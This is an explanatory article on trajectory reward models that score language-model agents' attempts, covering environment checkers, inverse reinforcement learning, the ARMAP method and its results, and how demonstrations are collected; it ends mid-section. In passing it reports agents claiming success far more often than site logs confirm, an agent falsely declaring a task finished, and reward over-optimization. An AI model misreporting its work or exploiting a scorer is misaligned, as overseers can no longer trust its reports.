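# Trajectory reward models for language-model agents learned from demonstrations

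## What a trajectory reward model is and when one is needed

A trajectory reward model is a trained model that takes a task instruction and an AI agent's trajectory and returns a score for how well the agent carried out the task. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, with each action and what the agent observed after it. The agents are language models that operate software by clicking and typing on web pages, running desktop programs, editing code or calling tools. Developers use a learned score when they have no program that can confirm the result.

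Training a trajectory reward model requires examples of both success and failure. The successes come from demonstrations, which are trajectories by a human or an expert agent that developers assume succeeded. People rarely record failures on purpose, so developers construct them, for instance by altering a good trajectory or pairing it with the wrong instruction.

### An agent's task as a decision process

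*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides working copies of common kinds of website for testing agents, including a shop, a code-hosting site and a forum modelled on Reddit. One of its 812 tasks tells the agent to post a question asking "whether I need a car in NYC". The agent has to find a suitable forum, open the form for a new post, fill it in and submit it.

Researchers usually describe a task like this as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step $t$ the website is in a state $s_t$, which includes the contents of its database and the user's session. The agent receives only an observation $o_t$, such as a screenshot or a text outline of the page, and chooses an action $a_t$, such as a click or a typed string. The site then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. The model that chooses the actions is the policy, $\pi(a_t \mid x, o_0, a_0, \ldots, o_t)$, where $x$ is the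 instruction. A full attempt of $T$ actions produces the trajectory $\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \ldots, a_{T-1}, o_T)$. In WebArena the same action in the same state always has the same effect. On real interfaces the effect often varies because networks lag and pages update themselves, as Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey of agents that work through graphical interfaces.

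A trajectory reward model has to estimate whether the agent succeeded, which depends on the final state $s_T$. The trajectory contains only observations, which may not be enough to determine this. They usually agree with the state, but the last page may show a confirmation when the post is in the wrong forum or waiting for a moderator. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2025) gives the example of a web form that appears to go through, although the page doesn't show whether each field was filled in correctly.

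### Environment checkers, and the tasks that lack them

An environment checker is a program that tests whether a task was done. For the New York question, the checker looks up the address of the newest post and tests that it contains "/f/nyc", then fetches the post's text and tests that it contains "a car in NYC". The agent passes however it reaches that result. Setting this up took some work. Three WebArena authors, all proficient in JavaScript, wrote the programs, and Zhou and colleagues hosted the websites themselves so that they could inspect and reset them. They avoided live sites because CAPTCHAs block agents and content changes without warning.

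Benchmarks on the live web reach hundreds of sites, but according to *WebPageBench* (2026) they have to contend with drifting content and anti-bot defences, and they rely on a judge model instead of a checker. An outside developer cannot query an airline's database to see what an agent booked. *Echo* (2026), a method for learning from the experience of deployed agents, notes that open-ended use offers no automatic way to tell whether a change met the user's actual aim. Writing a checker for one person's one-off request would often take more effort than the request justifies. In software work, unit tests serve as checkers, but a repository's existing tests may never exercise the behaviour that a new request concerns, so a patch can pass every test without meeting the request.

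Some results also have no single correct form. In WebArena tasks that ask for an answer in words, an agent may give a walking time as "2h58min" or "2 hour 58 minutes", so Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare such answers. They report that it did this almost perfectly, but matching two expressions of the same duration is much easier than judging whether a summary covers what its reader needed.

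An agent can't be relied on to judge its own success. *WebPageBench* records agents' claims of success separately from the site's log of events, and agents claimed success far more often than the log confirmed it.

The number of tasks that lack a checker is debatable. Hu and colleagues regard verifiability as a strength of graphical interfaces, since a changed address, an altered page structure or a confirmed database transaction is fairly objective evidence. This holds where the developer controls the site, so one option is to build such sites. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, had a coding agent clone 149 real websites, including their databases, and generate about 7,400 tasks with validation programs, at an average of $3.60 and 83.5 minutes per site. Four graduate students examined a small sample and found that 90% of the tasks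 were executable and 76% of the automatic verdicts were correct. Most of the wrong verdicts had a fixable cause (resetting a database reshuffled its random contents), but an error rate near one in four is high for something meant to serve as ground truth. A larger, similar project, *WebAnything* (2026), rebuilt 244 sites. The builder's own checks passed in 219 of 229 paired reports on those sites, but independent verification still found discrepancies in 39.

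Handwritten checkers also make mistakes. *Environment Maps* (2026) reports that WebArena's original programs passed some attempts that should have failed, where an agent had made up its answer or the format misled the check. The programs also failed some attempts that should have passed. *WebArena Verified*, an audit of all 812 tasks, reduced these wrongful failures by about 11% for the one agent it measured. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) treats it as an open question whether any automatic evaluator, rule-based or run on a language model, matches expert judgment of web trajectories. So when a study compares a learned score with a checker's result, some of the disagreement may come from the checker's errors.

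### Outcome rewards, process rewards and their uses

An outcome reward is one score for a whole attempt, $R(x, \tau)$. A process reward is a score for each step. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, defines the process reward as the value of an action under the current policy:

$$Q^{\pi}(h_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{k-t}\, r(h_k, a_k) \;\middle|\; h_t, a_t\right]$$

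Here $h_t$ is the history of observations and actions so far, $r$ is the reward, which typically arrives only at the end, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma = 1$ and the final reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, $Q^{\pi}$ is the probability that the agent will succeed if it takes this action now and then follows its usual policy. Opening a forum about Boston would lower that probability at once, long before any reward arrives. The drop would be smaller for a policy that is good at noticing its mistakes, because the value depends on which policy chooses the later actions. Other definitions avoid this dependence. For example, *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) scores a step by its progress through a checklist of subgoals.

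The simplest use of a score is best-of-n selection: sample $n$ attempts and keep the one that scores highest. This assumes that extra attempts do no harm, which may not be true on the live web. Kim and colleagues point out that an agent that tries eight times to book a plane ticket may end up with eight nonrefundable tickets. In such cases the reward model has to score candidate actions before the agent executes any of them, which requires a process reward. Choudhury did this with 16 candidates per turn in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. Success rose from 73.9% to 84.3% for the policy after one round of training, but only from 88.1% to 91.0% for the final policy. The reward models were trained using the game's own success signal, so these gains are not evidence that demonstrations alone would have been enough.

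Developers also use scores to train the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy attempts many tasks, the reward model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from an earlier version of the policy. Hu and colleagues put typical trajectories at 50 to 200 steps with a single reward at the end, so the training algorithm has to work out which steps earned it. A process reward eases that problem. Scoring errors matter more in training than in selection among a few samples, because the policy can drift towards whatever the reward model overrates. The learned score may then keep rising after true success has stalled, which is called reward over-optimization.

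### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to recover a reward from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a policy that earns a lot of it. The inverse problem starts with an expert's policy $\pi_E$ and looks for a reward under which the expert does at least as well as any alternative:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_E}[R(\tau)] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

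Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, and his 2000 paper with Andrew Ng, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first widely used methods. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to tasks such as driving, where people can show what they want more easily than they can write down how to trade off speed, comfort and distance. In 2016 Ho and Ermon framed imitation as training a policy against a classifier, which is itself trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes how work on language models adopted this approach. Choudhury adapted it to agents, learning process rewards from demonstrations without outcome labels.

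Setting $R$ to zero everywhere satisfies the inequality above, because every policy is then optimal, including the expert's. More data does not help. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that a constant reward still fits after any sequence of experiments. Many other rewards fit too, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress that this holds even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every score does not change the ranking of attempts. The ambiguity is a problem when rewards fit the demonstrations equally well but rank the other things an agent might do differently.

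*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the common response as adding assumptions until only one reward remains. Ng and Russell assumed that the right reward separates the expert from other policies as widely as possible. This rules out a constant reward, but it makes the chosen reward depend on which policies one compares with the expert.

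For trajectory reward models the dependence has an exact form. Suppose developers train a classifier $D(x, \tau)$ on equal numbers of successes and constructed failures. Let $p_+$ and $p_-$ be the probabilities of a trajectory among the successes and among the failures for instruction $x$. The best possible classifier outputs $D = p_+ / (p_+ + p_-)$. If the reward is the log-odds of that output, then

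$$R(x, \tau) = \log \frac{D}{1 - D} = \log p_+(\tau \mid x) - \log p_-(\tau \mid x)$$

Half of the formula describes the failures that the developers chose. If all the failures for the New York task stop before the agent submits the form, submission alone separates the successes from the failures. A model that has learned only this difference will produce a false positive when the agent posts the question to the wrong forum, meaning that it will score a failed trajectory as a success.

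Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn of a related shortcut in written reasoning, where a critic trained with expert text labelled good and the model's own text labelled bad tends to learn the difference in style. To counter this, they label any model attempt that reaches the expert's answer as good, and add corrupted copies of expert solutions to the bad examples.

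### Why not simply imitate the demonstrations?

Anyone who holds good demonstrations could skip the reward and train the agent to copy them. This is imitation learning, also called behaviour cloning, and it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\sum_{i} \log \pi(a_i \mid x_i, h_i)$$

over the expert's recorded actions $a_i$. It needs no failures and no scorer, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as the way most language agents learned as of 2025.

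The classic objection is that errors compound. A cloned agent that makes one wrong click lands on a page the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow and is more likely to go wrong again. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) restate the standard result that if the agent errs at rate $\epsilon$ on the pages the expert visits, the best general bound on its expected mistakes over $T$ steps grows as $T^2\epsilon$. If the agent can practise in the environment while the expert corrects it, the bound grows only as $T\epsilon$. With a 1% error rate and 20 steps, roughly the median length of the hard tasks that Kim and colleagues collected, those terms come to 4 and 0.2 mistakes.

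These are worst cases, and the objection is weaker for language models than it looks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses cloning with the logarithmic loss above, which language models use. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the squared Hellinger distance between the expert's and the clone's distributions over whole trajectories is, with probability $1 - \delta$, at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. This bound does not depend explicitly on the length of the task, although a longer task may need a larger set of candidates.

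Training a reward model and then optimising a policy against it often works better than fitting the policy directly, even though the reward model cannot contain more information than its training data. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods yield the same policy under ideal conditions, with reward models and policies drawn from equivalent classes. Of the explanations it examines for the difference in practice, the best supported is that judging is simpler than doing on many problems, so a good judge can be learned from less data than a good policy. Its experiments concerned text summaries and human preferences, but the New York task fits the pattern, since its checker is four short lines while the agent has to navigate an entire site. The explanation fits less well when judging means redoing the work, such as searching for flights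 again to confirm that an agent found the cheapest one.

A reward model is also better than a cloned policy at ranking attempts by any agent, including one that its developers cannot retrain. A cloned policy can rank attempts by the probability it assigns them, but it would give a low rank to a valid shortcut that the expert never took.

The most direct comparison comes from reasoning problems. Fanconi and colleagues trained three language models on demonstrations for school mathematics, general science and medical questions. Rewards learned from those demonstrations beat plain imitation in 7 of 9 pairings of model and subject. For example, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% accuracy on school mathematics with learned rewards, against 70.1% with imitation. The count of 7 is somewhat generous because it uses the best of three versions of the reward for each pairing. The method also relied on comparing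 final answers with the expert's, which is nearly as good as having a checker when a problem has one right answer, but a question posted to a forum has no such answer to compare.

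## The whole procedure in one worked case

*ARMAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains trajectory reward models without expert demonstrations, human labels or an environment checker. A language model invents tasks, an agent attempts them, and the language model turns the attempts into pairs of good and bad trajectories. A small model learns from these pairs to score attempts, and other agents use its scores to choose among their own attempts. The test environments do have programs that compute a true score, which Chen and colleagues used to measure the results.

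### Making the training pairs

One of the environments is a simulated shop. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, stocked it with 1.18 million real products from Amazon. An agent types a search, opens product pages, picks options such as a size or colour, and clicks a button to buy. ARMAP produces training data for an environment like this in four steps:

1. Llama-70B, an open-weight language model with 70 billion parameters, reads an observation from the environment and a few sample instructions, and proposes a new instruction.
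2. An agent attempts the task.
3. The language model reads the finished trajectory and rewrites the instruction to fit what the agent did.
4. The system changes some of the actions to produce another trajectory, which should fail the rewritten instruction.

Rewriting the instruction is a form of hindsight relabeling, which replaces an agent's original task with one that its trajectory did accomplish. The system can then use attempts that failed at the original task, although the rewritten instruction may be wrong.

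In one published pair of WebShop trajectories, the instruction is to buy two Bluetooth speaker units with 4 ohm impedance and 6 watts of power for less than $50. In the good trajectory, the agent buys a 4 ohm, 6 watt unit for $28.36. In the bad one, it pays $42.66 for a product that comes only in 10, 15 and 20 watt versions. The bad purchase meets the price and impedance requirements but has the wrong wattage, so a reward model has to compare the product page with the instruction to distinguish the two trajectories.

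A published pair from ScienceWorld is much easier. *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduced this text simulation of elementary-school science, which has ten locations and 30 kinds of task. The instruction is to find a jug in the greenhouse and move it to a green box in the kitchen. In the bad trajectory, the agent goes to the greenhouse, then tries to connect a painting to the kitchen and itself to a bathtub. A model could reject that trajectory without using the instruction. The two examples show that the difficulty can vary widely, but not how common each kind of failure is in the data.

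Chen and colleagues made 2,436 pairs for WebShop, 4,064 for ScienceWorld and 37,885 for Game of 24, a number puzzle. The WebShop pairs used the most tokens (word fragments), about 2,700 each.

### Training the scorer

The scorer is VILA-3B, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters that can read screenshots as well as text. Such a model normally produces words, so Chen and colleagues added a layer that converts its last internal state into a single number, $R_\theta(x, \tau)$, where $\theta$ stands for the trainable weights. Each environment has its own scorer. Heaplax's *ARMAP-RM-LoRA*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains four of them, one each for WebShop, ScienceWorld, Game of 24 and the household game ALFWorld.

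Training minimises a loss over pairs of a good trajectory $\tau^+$ and a bad trajectory $\tau^-$ for the same instruction:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\tau^+,\tau^-)}\left[\log \sigma\big(R_\theta(x,\tau^+) - R_\theta(x,\tau^-)\big)\right]$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. We can read the result as the scorer's probability that $\tau^+$ is the better trajectory.

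Suppose the scorer gives 1.2 to the 6 watt purchase and 0.4 to the other one (both scores are invented). The difference is 0.8, $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, and the loss is $-\log 0.69 \approx 0.37$. If the scores were swapped, $\sigma(-0.8)$ would be about 0.31 and the loss would be 1.17. The slope of the loss would also be steeper (0.69 against 0.31), so pairs scored in the wrong order change the weights more. Once the difference reaches 4, the loss is only 0.02 and the pair barely changes the weights. Pairs as easy as the one with the painting probably reach that difference early in training.

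The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. A score of 1.2 is therefore not a probability of success, and the loss doesn't define a threshold between success and failure.

Chen and colleagues also tried training the scorer to output 1 for every good trajectory and 0 for every bad one. The pairwise loss did better in all 16 comparisons on ScienceWorld, sometimes by a lot. On one set of tasks, choosing the Llama-70B attempt that the scorer rated highest gave an average of 57.3 with the pairwise loss and 47.2 with the 0/1 targets. Chen and colleagues suggest that comparisons capture finer preferences. It may also help that the pairwise loss doesn't require trajectories from different tasks to be scored on a common scale.

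### Three ways to use the score

The simplest is best-of-n selection, which picks from $n$ independent attempts:

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau_i \in \{\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_n\}} R_\theta(x, \tau_i)$$

If an agent succeeds on one attempt in ten, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. A perfect scorer would achieve that rate. A scorer that picked at random would leave the agent at 10%, and one that tended to pick failures would push it lower. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a paper on coding agents, points out that the scores arrive only after all the attempts have finished, so they cannot guide any of the agent's actions.

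*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) makes the attempts one after another. After each failed attempt, a language model writes a note about what went wrong, and the agent reads its recent notes before trying again. It stops when an evaluator accepts an attempt. ARMAP uses the reward model as the evaluator, accepts any attempt that scores above a threshold, and allows up to ten attempts for most tasks. The loss doesn't fix the scale of the scores, so Chen and colleagues set the threshold separately for different tasks and agents. If no attempt passes, the agent submits its last one in WebShop and its first one in ScienceWorld. It is unclear how a developer without a checker would make these choices well.

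Monte Carlo tree search uses the scores to decide which actions to explore. It builds a tree in which each node is a state of the environment and each branch is an action. On every round it follows promising branches from the start, tries something new, scores the resulting trajectory and updates the records along the path. ARMAP records how often the search has taken action $a$ in state $s$, written $N(s,a)$, and the highest predicted reward it has found that way, $Q(s,a)$. The search prefers actions with high values and actions it has rarely tried. A standard rule for balancing these picks the action with the largest

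$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state and $c$ controls how much the search explores. Say that $c = 1$ and the search has visited a page of results nine times. It opened product A six times, with a best score of 0.8, and product B three times, with a best score of 0.6. The totals are 1.41 for A and 1.46 for B, so it opens B next.

In one of the published WebShop examples, the tree search goes back and searches again when the results don't include the right item, while the other methods continue with the results they have. But because $Q$ keeps the maximum, one overrated trajectory is enough to make an action look good for the rest of the tree search. The method also needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, which is possible in a simulator but may not be in a real shop.

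Keeping the scorer separate from the agent also lets a developer change the goal without retraining anything. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the product's price from the scorer's output, the average price Llama-70B paid with tree search fell from $97.90 to $69.00. Its WebShop score also fell, from 66.8 to 62.4.

### Results for strong and weak agents

The benchmark scores need some care, because two of the three environments give partial credit. For a purchase of the right type of product, WebShop's reward is

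$$r = \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + \text{price within limit}}{\text{attributes requested} + \text{options requested} + 1}$$

where the price term is 1 or 0. A lower factor multiplies the result when the product is of the wrong type. One instruction asks for black-and-blue sneakers that are waterproof, have soft soles and cost under $90. Waterproof sneakers with hard soles, in the right colour and price range, earn 0.75. The human experts whom Yao and colleagues tested averaged 82.1 out of 100 but fully satisfied only 59.6% of the instructions. ScienceWorld likewise gives credit for subgoals such as turning on the stove. Game of 24, which asks for an arithmetic expression that makes 24 from four given numbers, counts only complete solutions. A few lines of code can check those exactly, so the puzzle is a test of the method and not a place where anyone needs it.

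ScienceWorld has two sets of test tasks. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) used 194 "seen" tasks and 241 "unseen" ones, where something essential has changed. For example, the agent may have to boil lead after training on boiling water. The labels are relative to the demonstrations that Song and colleagues used to train their own agents. ARMAP's reward model was trained on tasks that a language model generated in the same simulator, so the unseen tasks may not have been as new to it.

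The table gives results for the largest and smallest of the four agents in the main experiments. "Greedy" means the agent makes one attempt and always takes its most probable action, and "sampling" means it makes one attempt with some randomness.

| Agent and method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, sampling | 52.0 | 53.9 | 50.6 | 9.6 |
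| Llama-70B, greedy | 50.4 | 57.2 | 55.1 | 6.0 |
| Llama-70B, Reflexion | 56.5 | 59.0 | 56.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama-70B, best-of-n | 62.0 | 57.3 | 57.0 | 19.0 |
| Llama-70B, tree search | 66.8 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 24.0 |
| Phi-3.8B, sampling | 34.7 | 10.0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| Phi-3.8B, greedy | 42.4 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| Phi-3.8B, Reflexion | 53.3 | 9.6 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| Phi-3.8B, best-of-n | 52.1 | 20.0 | 17.0 | 9.0 |
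| Phi-3.8B, tree search | 53.7 | 28.3 | 24.3 | 10.0 |

The searches explored up to 10 trajectories per task in WebShop and ScienceWorld, and up to 100 in Game of 24. On the unseen ScienceWorld tasks, tree search raised Phi-3.8B's score from 6.5 to 24.3. Llama-70B's score rose only from 55.1 to 55.9, which could easily be chance with 241 tasks.

Chen and colleagues conclude that weaker agents gain more on average because they produce more poor trajectories for the reward model to reject. This fits the ScienceWorld results but not the others. In WebShop, tree search raised Llama-70B's score by 16.4 points over greedy and Phi-3.8B's by 11.3. Averaged over the three environments, with the two ScienceWorld sets counted as one, the gains were 12.5 points for Phi-3.8B, 10.1 for Mistral-7B, 3.7 for Llama-8B and 11.8 for Llama-70B. *AgentRM* (Xia, 2025) reports larger gains for stronger agents with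 another learned reward model. An agent's strength is therefore a poor guide to how much a reward model will help it.

On ScienceWorld, Phi-3.8B scored slightly lower with Reflexion than with plain sampling. Chen and colleagues suspect that an agent needs to be fairly capable before it can learn from its own notes.

Any scorer is also limited by the agent's attempts, since even a perfect scorer can only choose among them. Song and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to imitate 1,483 expert ScienceWorld trajectories, and it scored 67.4 on seen tasks and 53.0 on unseen ones. When they sampled ten attempts and picked the best using the environment's reward, the scores rose only to 70.2 and 57.6.

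That imitating agent also outscored every ARMAP configuration on the seen tasks, although it was a tenth the size of Llama-70B. The comparison is loose because ARMAP's agents were limited to ten actions per trajectory and may have run out on longer tasks; the expert trajectories averaged 14.4 turns. Still, the result suggests that a developer who already has good demonstrations should try imitation before building a pipeline like this one.

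### How much did the trained scorer contribute?

Chen and colleagues compared the reward model with two alternatives on the seen ScienceWorld tasks. To test whether they could have trained an agent directly, they trained the same VILA-3B model to imitate the good trajectories from the pairs. It scored 18.6, while Phi-3.8B with the reward model scored 20.0 using best-of-n selection and 28.3 using tree search. They took this as evidence that a reward model is easier to learn than a policy. The evidence is weak, because the searches could explore up to ten trajectories per task while the imitating policy had no search, and best-of-n selection scored only 1.4 points higher.

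The other alternative was a prompted judge, meaning a general model that rates trajectories without training for the purpose. Llama-70B received two worked examples and a request to score each trajectory from 0 to 1. With Phi-3.8B as the agent, the results were:

| Scorer | Best-of-n | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted Llama-70B | 16.0 | 26.5 |
| Trained VILA-3B | 20.0 | 28.3 |

The trained scorer is ahead both times, but a 1.8-point lead on 194 tasks is small. Its clearest advantage is that it is cheaper to run, because it is more than 20 times smaller than the judge. The test involved only the weakest agent, so it doesn't show which scorer would better distinguish between the more plausible attempts of a strong agent.

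The choice of model to write the training pairs seems to matter less than one might expect. Best-of-n selection raised Llama-8B's score on the unseen tasks from 23.8 to 28.1 when Llama-70B had written the pairs, and to 26.9 when the much smaller Phi-3.8B had written them.

The choice of scorer and the amount of data matter more, at least for a strong agent. Llama-70B scored 53.9 on the seen tasks with a single sample, and picking at random from ten samples should score about the same. Random choice would therefore have beaten the scorer in each of the following cases. A scorer trained on a twenty-fifth of the data, or roughly 160 pairs, chose trajectories that averaged 50.6. Replacing VILA-3B with LLaVA-13B, a larger model of an older design, lowered the average to 44.3, and the 0-or-1 training target from earlier gave 47.2.

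Chen and colleagues write that performance "does not dramatically decrease" with less data. For Phi-3.8B, even the scorer trained on the least data raised the score from 10.0 for a single sample to 13.9. Many of a weak agent's attempts probably fail in obvious ways that a crude scorer can detect. A developer who tested a scorer only on a weak agent might therefore miss that it harms a strong one.

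Chen and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4o, the strongest agent in their experiments. They sampled five attempts at each ALFWorld task. Selecting among these gave success rates of 84% and 95% on two sets of tasks, compared with 82% and 90% for greedy attempts. The gains were small, but the agent had little room to improve.

### Where the scores went wrong

The most common error was overlooking one of several conditions. In one WebShop case, the reward model favoured a product with a suitable price and size but missed a requirement about fluoride, which appeared only in the product description. WebShop's partial credit makes such errors look minor, since a purchase that meets three of four conditions still earns 0.75 even though the shopper may have to return it.

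Other errors came from missing common sense or knowledge. The reward model gave a blackout shade's colour priority over its size, though a shade of the wrong size is useless. In a ScienceWorld task about which animals live longest and shortest, it could not judge the lifespans of dragonflies and chipmunks. Chen and colleagues propose adding a prompted language model to supply the missing common sense and knowledge, and training on pairs with more detailed conditions. These pairs should help with the fluoride problem, provided that some of the bad trajectories break only the detailed condition.

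ARMAP's good examples are also limited because they are relabeled attempts by an agent, so they cover only what that agent managed to do, on purpose or by accident. If Llama-70B never completed a certain kind of task, the reward model's training data has no successful example of it, and better examples of failure would not fill that gap.

ARMAP uses the score only for selection and does not update the agents, so these experiments do not test how reliable the scorer would remain if an agent were trained on its scores.

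The agents date from 2024 and are weak by current standards, but more recent work suggests that selection can still help much stronger ones. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, trained Scout, a scorer with 4 billion parameters, and used it to pick among agents' attempts. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues. But Scout learned from real agent runs in which people had checked the individual steps, so its results don't show that constructed failures would be enough to train a scorer for agents this capable.

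## Collecting demonstrations and establishing that they succeeded

ARMAP's good examples covered only what its agent managed to do. For harder tasks, developers usually record people or a stronger agent, or collect traces from agents already in use. They then need evidence that each attempt succeeded.

### Recordings of people

*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) describes AgentNet, a set of 22,625 tasks that people carried out on their own computers. The tasks average 18.6 steps, and about 12,000 were done on Windows and about 5,000 each on macOS and Ubuntu. A background tool recorded the screen, the mouse and keyboard, and the accessibility tree, which is the text description of an interface that screen readers use. Annotators chose their own tasks from about 200 popular applications and websites, and wrote an instruction for each recording. The work took six months and cost about $20,000,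 or less than a dollar per task.

Reviewers graded every task as rejected, ok, good or excellent. The grades reflect how clear, varied and complex the tasks were, not whether the annotator completed them correctly. Annotators uploaded 24,095 tasks, and the review seems to have removed about 6% of them, including some that contained private information or were too short. There seems to be no published estimate of how many of the remaining demonstrations didn't fully carry out their instructions. The main reason to trust them is that the person who wrote the instruction also did the task. This makes major failures unlikely, but an annotator could still forget to save a changed setting.

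*ScaleCUA* (Liu, Xie et al., 2025) collected 19,000 trajectories from Windows, macOS, Linux, Android, iOS and the web, but only about 4,000 show experts pursuing a goal. The other 15,000 came from a program that explored interfaces at random. Liu and colleagues had also tried exploring with language models, but this produced less varied trajectories. Because a random trajectory has no assigned task, it counts as a success only if someone later writes an instruction that fits it.

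Later work tends to overlook this difference. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists ScaleCUA among datasets that contain only perfect trajectories. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 ScaleCUA trajectories as successes, more than the experts recorded. Other developers rely on experts throughout, as Web-Shepherd's did for its training trajectories. *CUA-Suite* (2026) adds human-annotated videos from 12 categories of desktop application and lists reward modelling among their uses.

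A demonstration can succeed overall and still contain wrong steps. AgentNet deliberately allows such demonstrations so that agents can learn to notice mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares the screenshots before and after each action, and the agent's training skips any step that Claude flags as wrong or redundant. *WebSTAR* (2025) and *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) also report wrong steps in agents' successful attempts. These steps do little harm to an outcome reward, but a process reward trained to treat every demonstrated step as good would learn to score some bad steps as good.

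*GUI-Libra* (2026) describes a stricter filter for removing steps with wrong action types or inaccurate click positions from human recordings. A model predicts each action ten times, and the filter drops the step if fewer than three predictions match the recording. This should catch many mislabelled clicks, but it would also drop correct actions that the model rarely predicts, such as an unusual shortcut.

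### Successes from stronger agents

The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes collecting trajectories from a closed frontier agent, because a stronger agent produces more successes with the same amount of compute. An automatic cleaning process then keeps only complete, high-quality attempts. This process agreed with human spot-checks on 94% of a sample of 320 trajectories.

That figure does not give the share of failures among the accepted trajectories, which also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose the agent succeeds at rate $p$ and the check is wrong at rate $e$ on successes and failures alike. The share of accepted trajectories that are really failures is

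$$\frac{(1-p)\,e}{(1-p)\,e + p\,(1-e)}$$

With $e = 0.06$, about 2% of the accepted set would be failures if the agent succeeds on 80% of tasks, and about 20% would be if it succeeds on 20%. A stronger agent therefore gives cleaner data even if the check is no better. But as with ARMAP, tasks that the agent can't do are missing from the data.

*ANCHOR* (2026) reports that generating each successful desktop trajectory this way cost $0.47. AgentNet's human recordings cost only about $1.40 each, including the reasoning that a model added to every step, so price alone is a weak reason to avoid human demonstrations.

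### What demonstrations leave out

People who know an application rarely get badly lost in it, so their recordings contain few examples of recovery. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of command-line agents, notes that filtering for success can remove failed installations, rollbacks and other episodes that could teach an agent to recover.

The mistakes that do appear in demonstrations also differ from those that agents make. In AgentNet, 84.3% of errors are slips in carrying out an action, such as a misplaced click. When Hu and colleagues examined 619 failed attempts by six agents, they traced 57.3% to planning or perception. Half of the errors they annotated took 17 or more steps to become visible. In one example, an agent asked to repeat a user's usual salad order failed to open the order history at step 3 but carried on. The mistake surfaced only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported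 that it had finished. Training on smooth demonstrations does little to teach a reward model to connect events so far apart. The model may also give a lower score to a successful attempt that contains a long detour.

Hu and colleagues produced 8,577 trajectories in which an agent makes a real mistake and later repairs it. They kept a trajectory only if a verifier confirmed the final result, so developers without a verifier cannot use this method.

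Demonstrations also show only one route through each task. An agent can reopen a closed browser tab with a keyboard shortcut or through the history menu, but a recording contains only the method the annotator used. Wang and colleagues added alternative valid actions by hand at each step in a test set of 100 AgentNet tasks. They note that annotators may not know the most efficient method, such as writing a script.

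Hu and colleagues report that frontier agents tend to use the command line when they have one, and leave few or no screenshots. GPT 5.5 officially scored 45.1% on the benchmark MyPCBench, but 85.0% when the judge also read terminal output and tool responses. Part of the increase arises because the higher score counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. Still, a reward model trained only on recordings of people clicking may have no basis for judging command-line attempts.

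Demonstrations can also lack tasks that an agent should refuse or report as impossible. Liu and colleagues left out examples of refusal when training their agents to locate items on a screen, because they feared that the agents would give up too easily. All of their models scored 0.0 on the refusal part of the OSWorld-G benchmark. A reward model trained on similar data would have no example where stopping before the task was done was correct, so it might prefer an agent that bought a substitute for an out-of-stock product to one that reported the problem.

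### Evidence from deployed use

Agents in daily use produce far more traces than anyone could record on purpose, and what users do with the results is evidence of whether the agent succeeded. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 38,241 conversations between users and the coding agent OpenHands. They divided these into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent declared the work finished.

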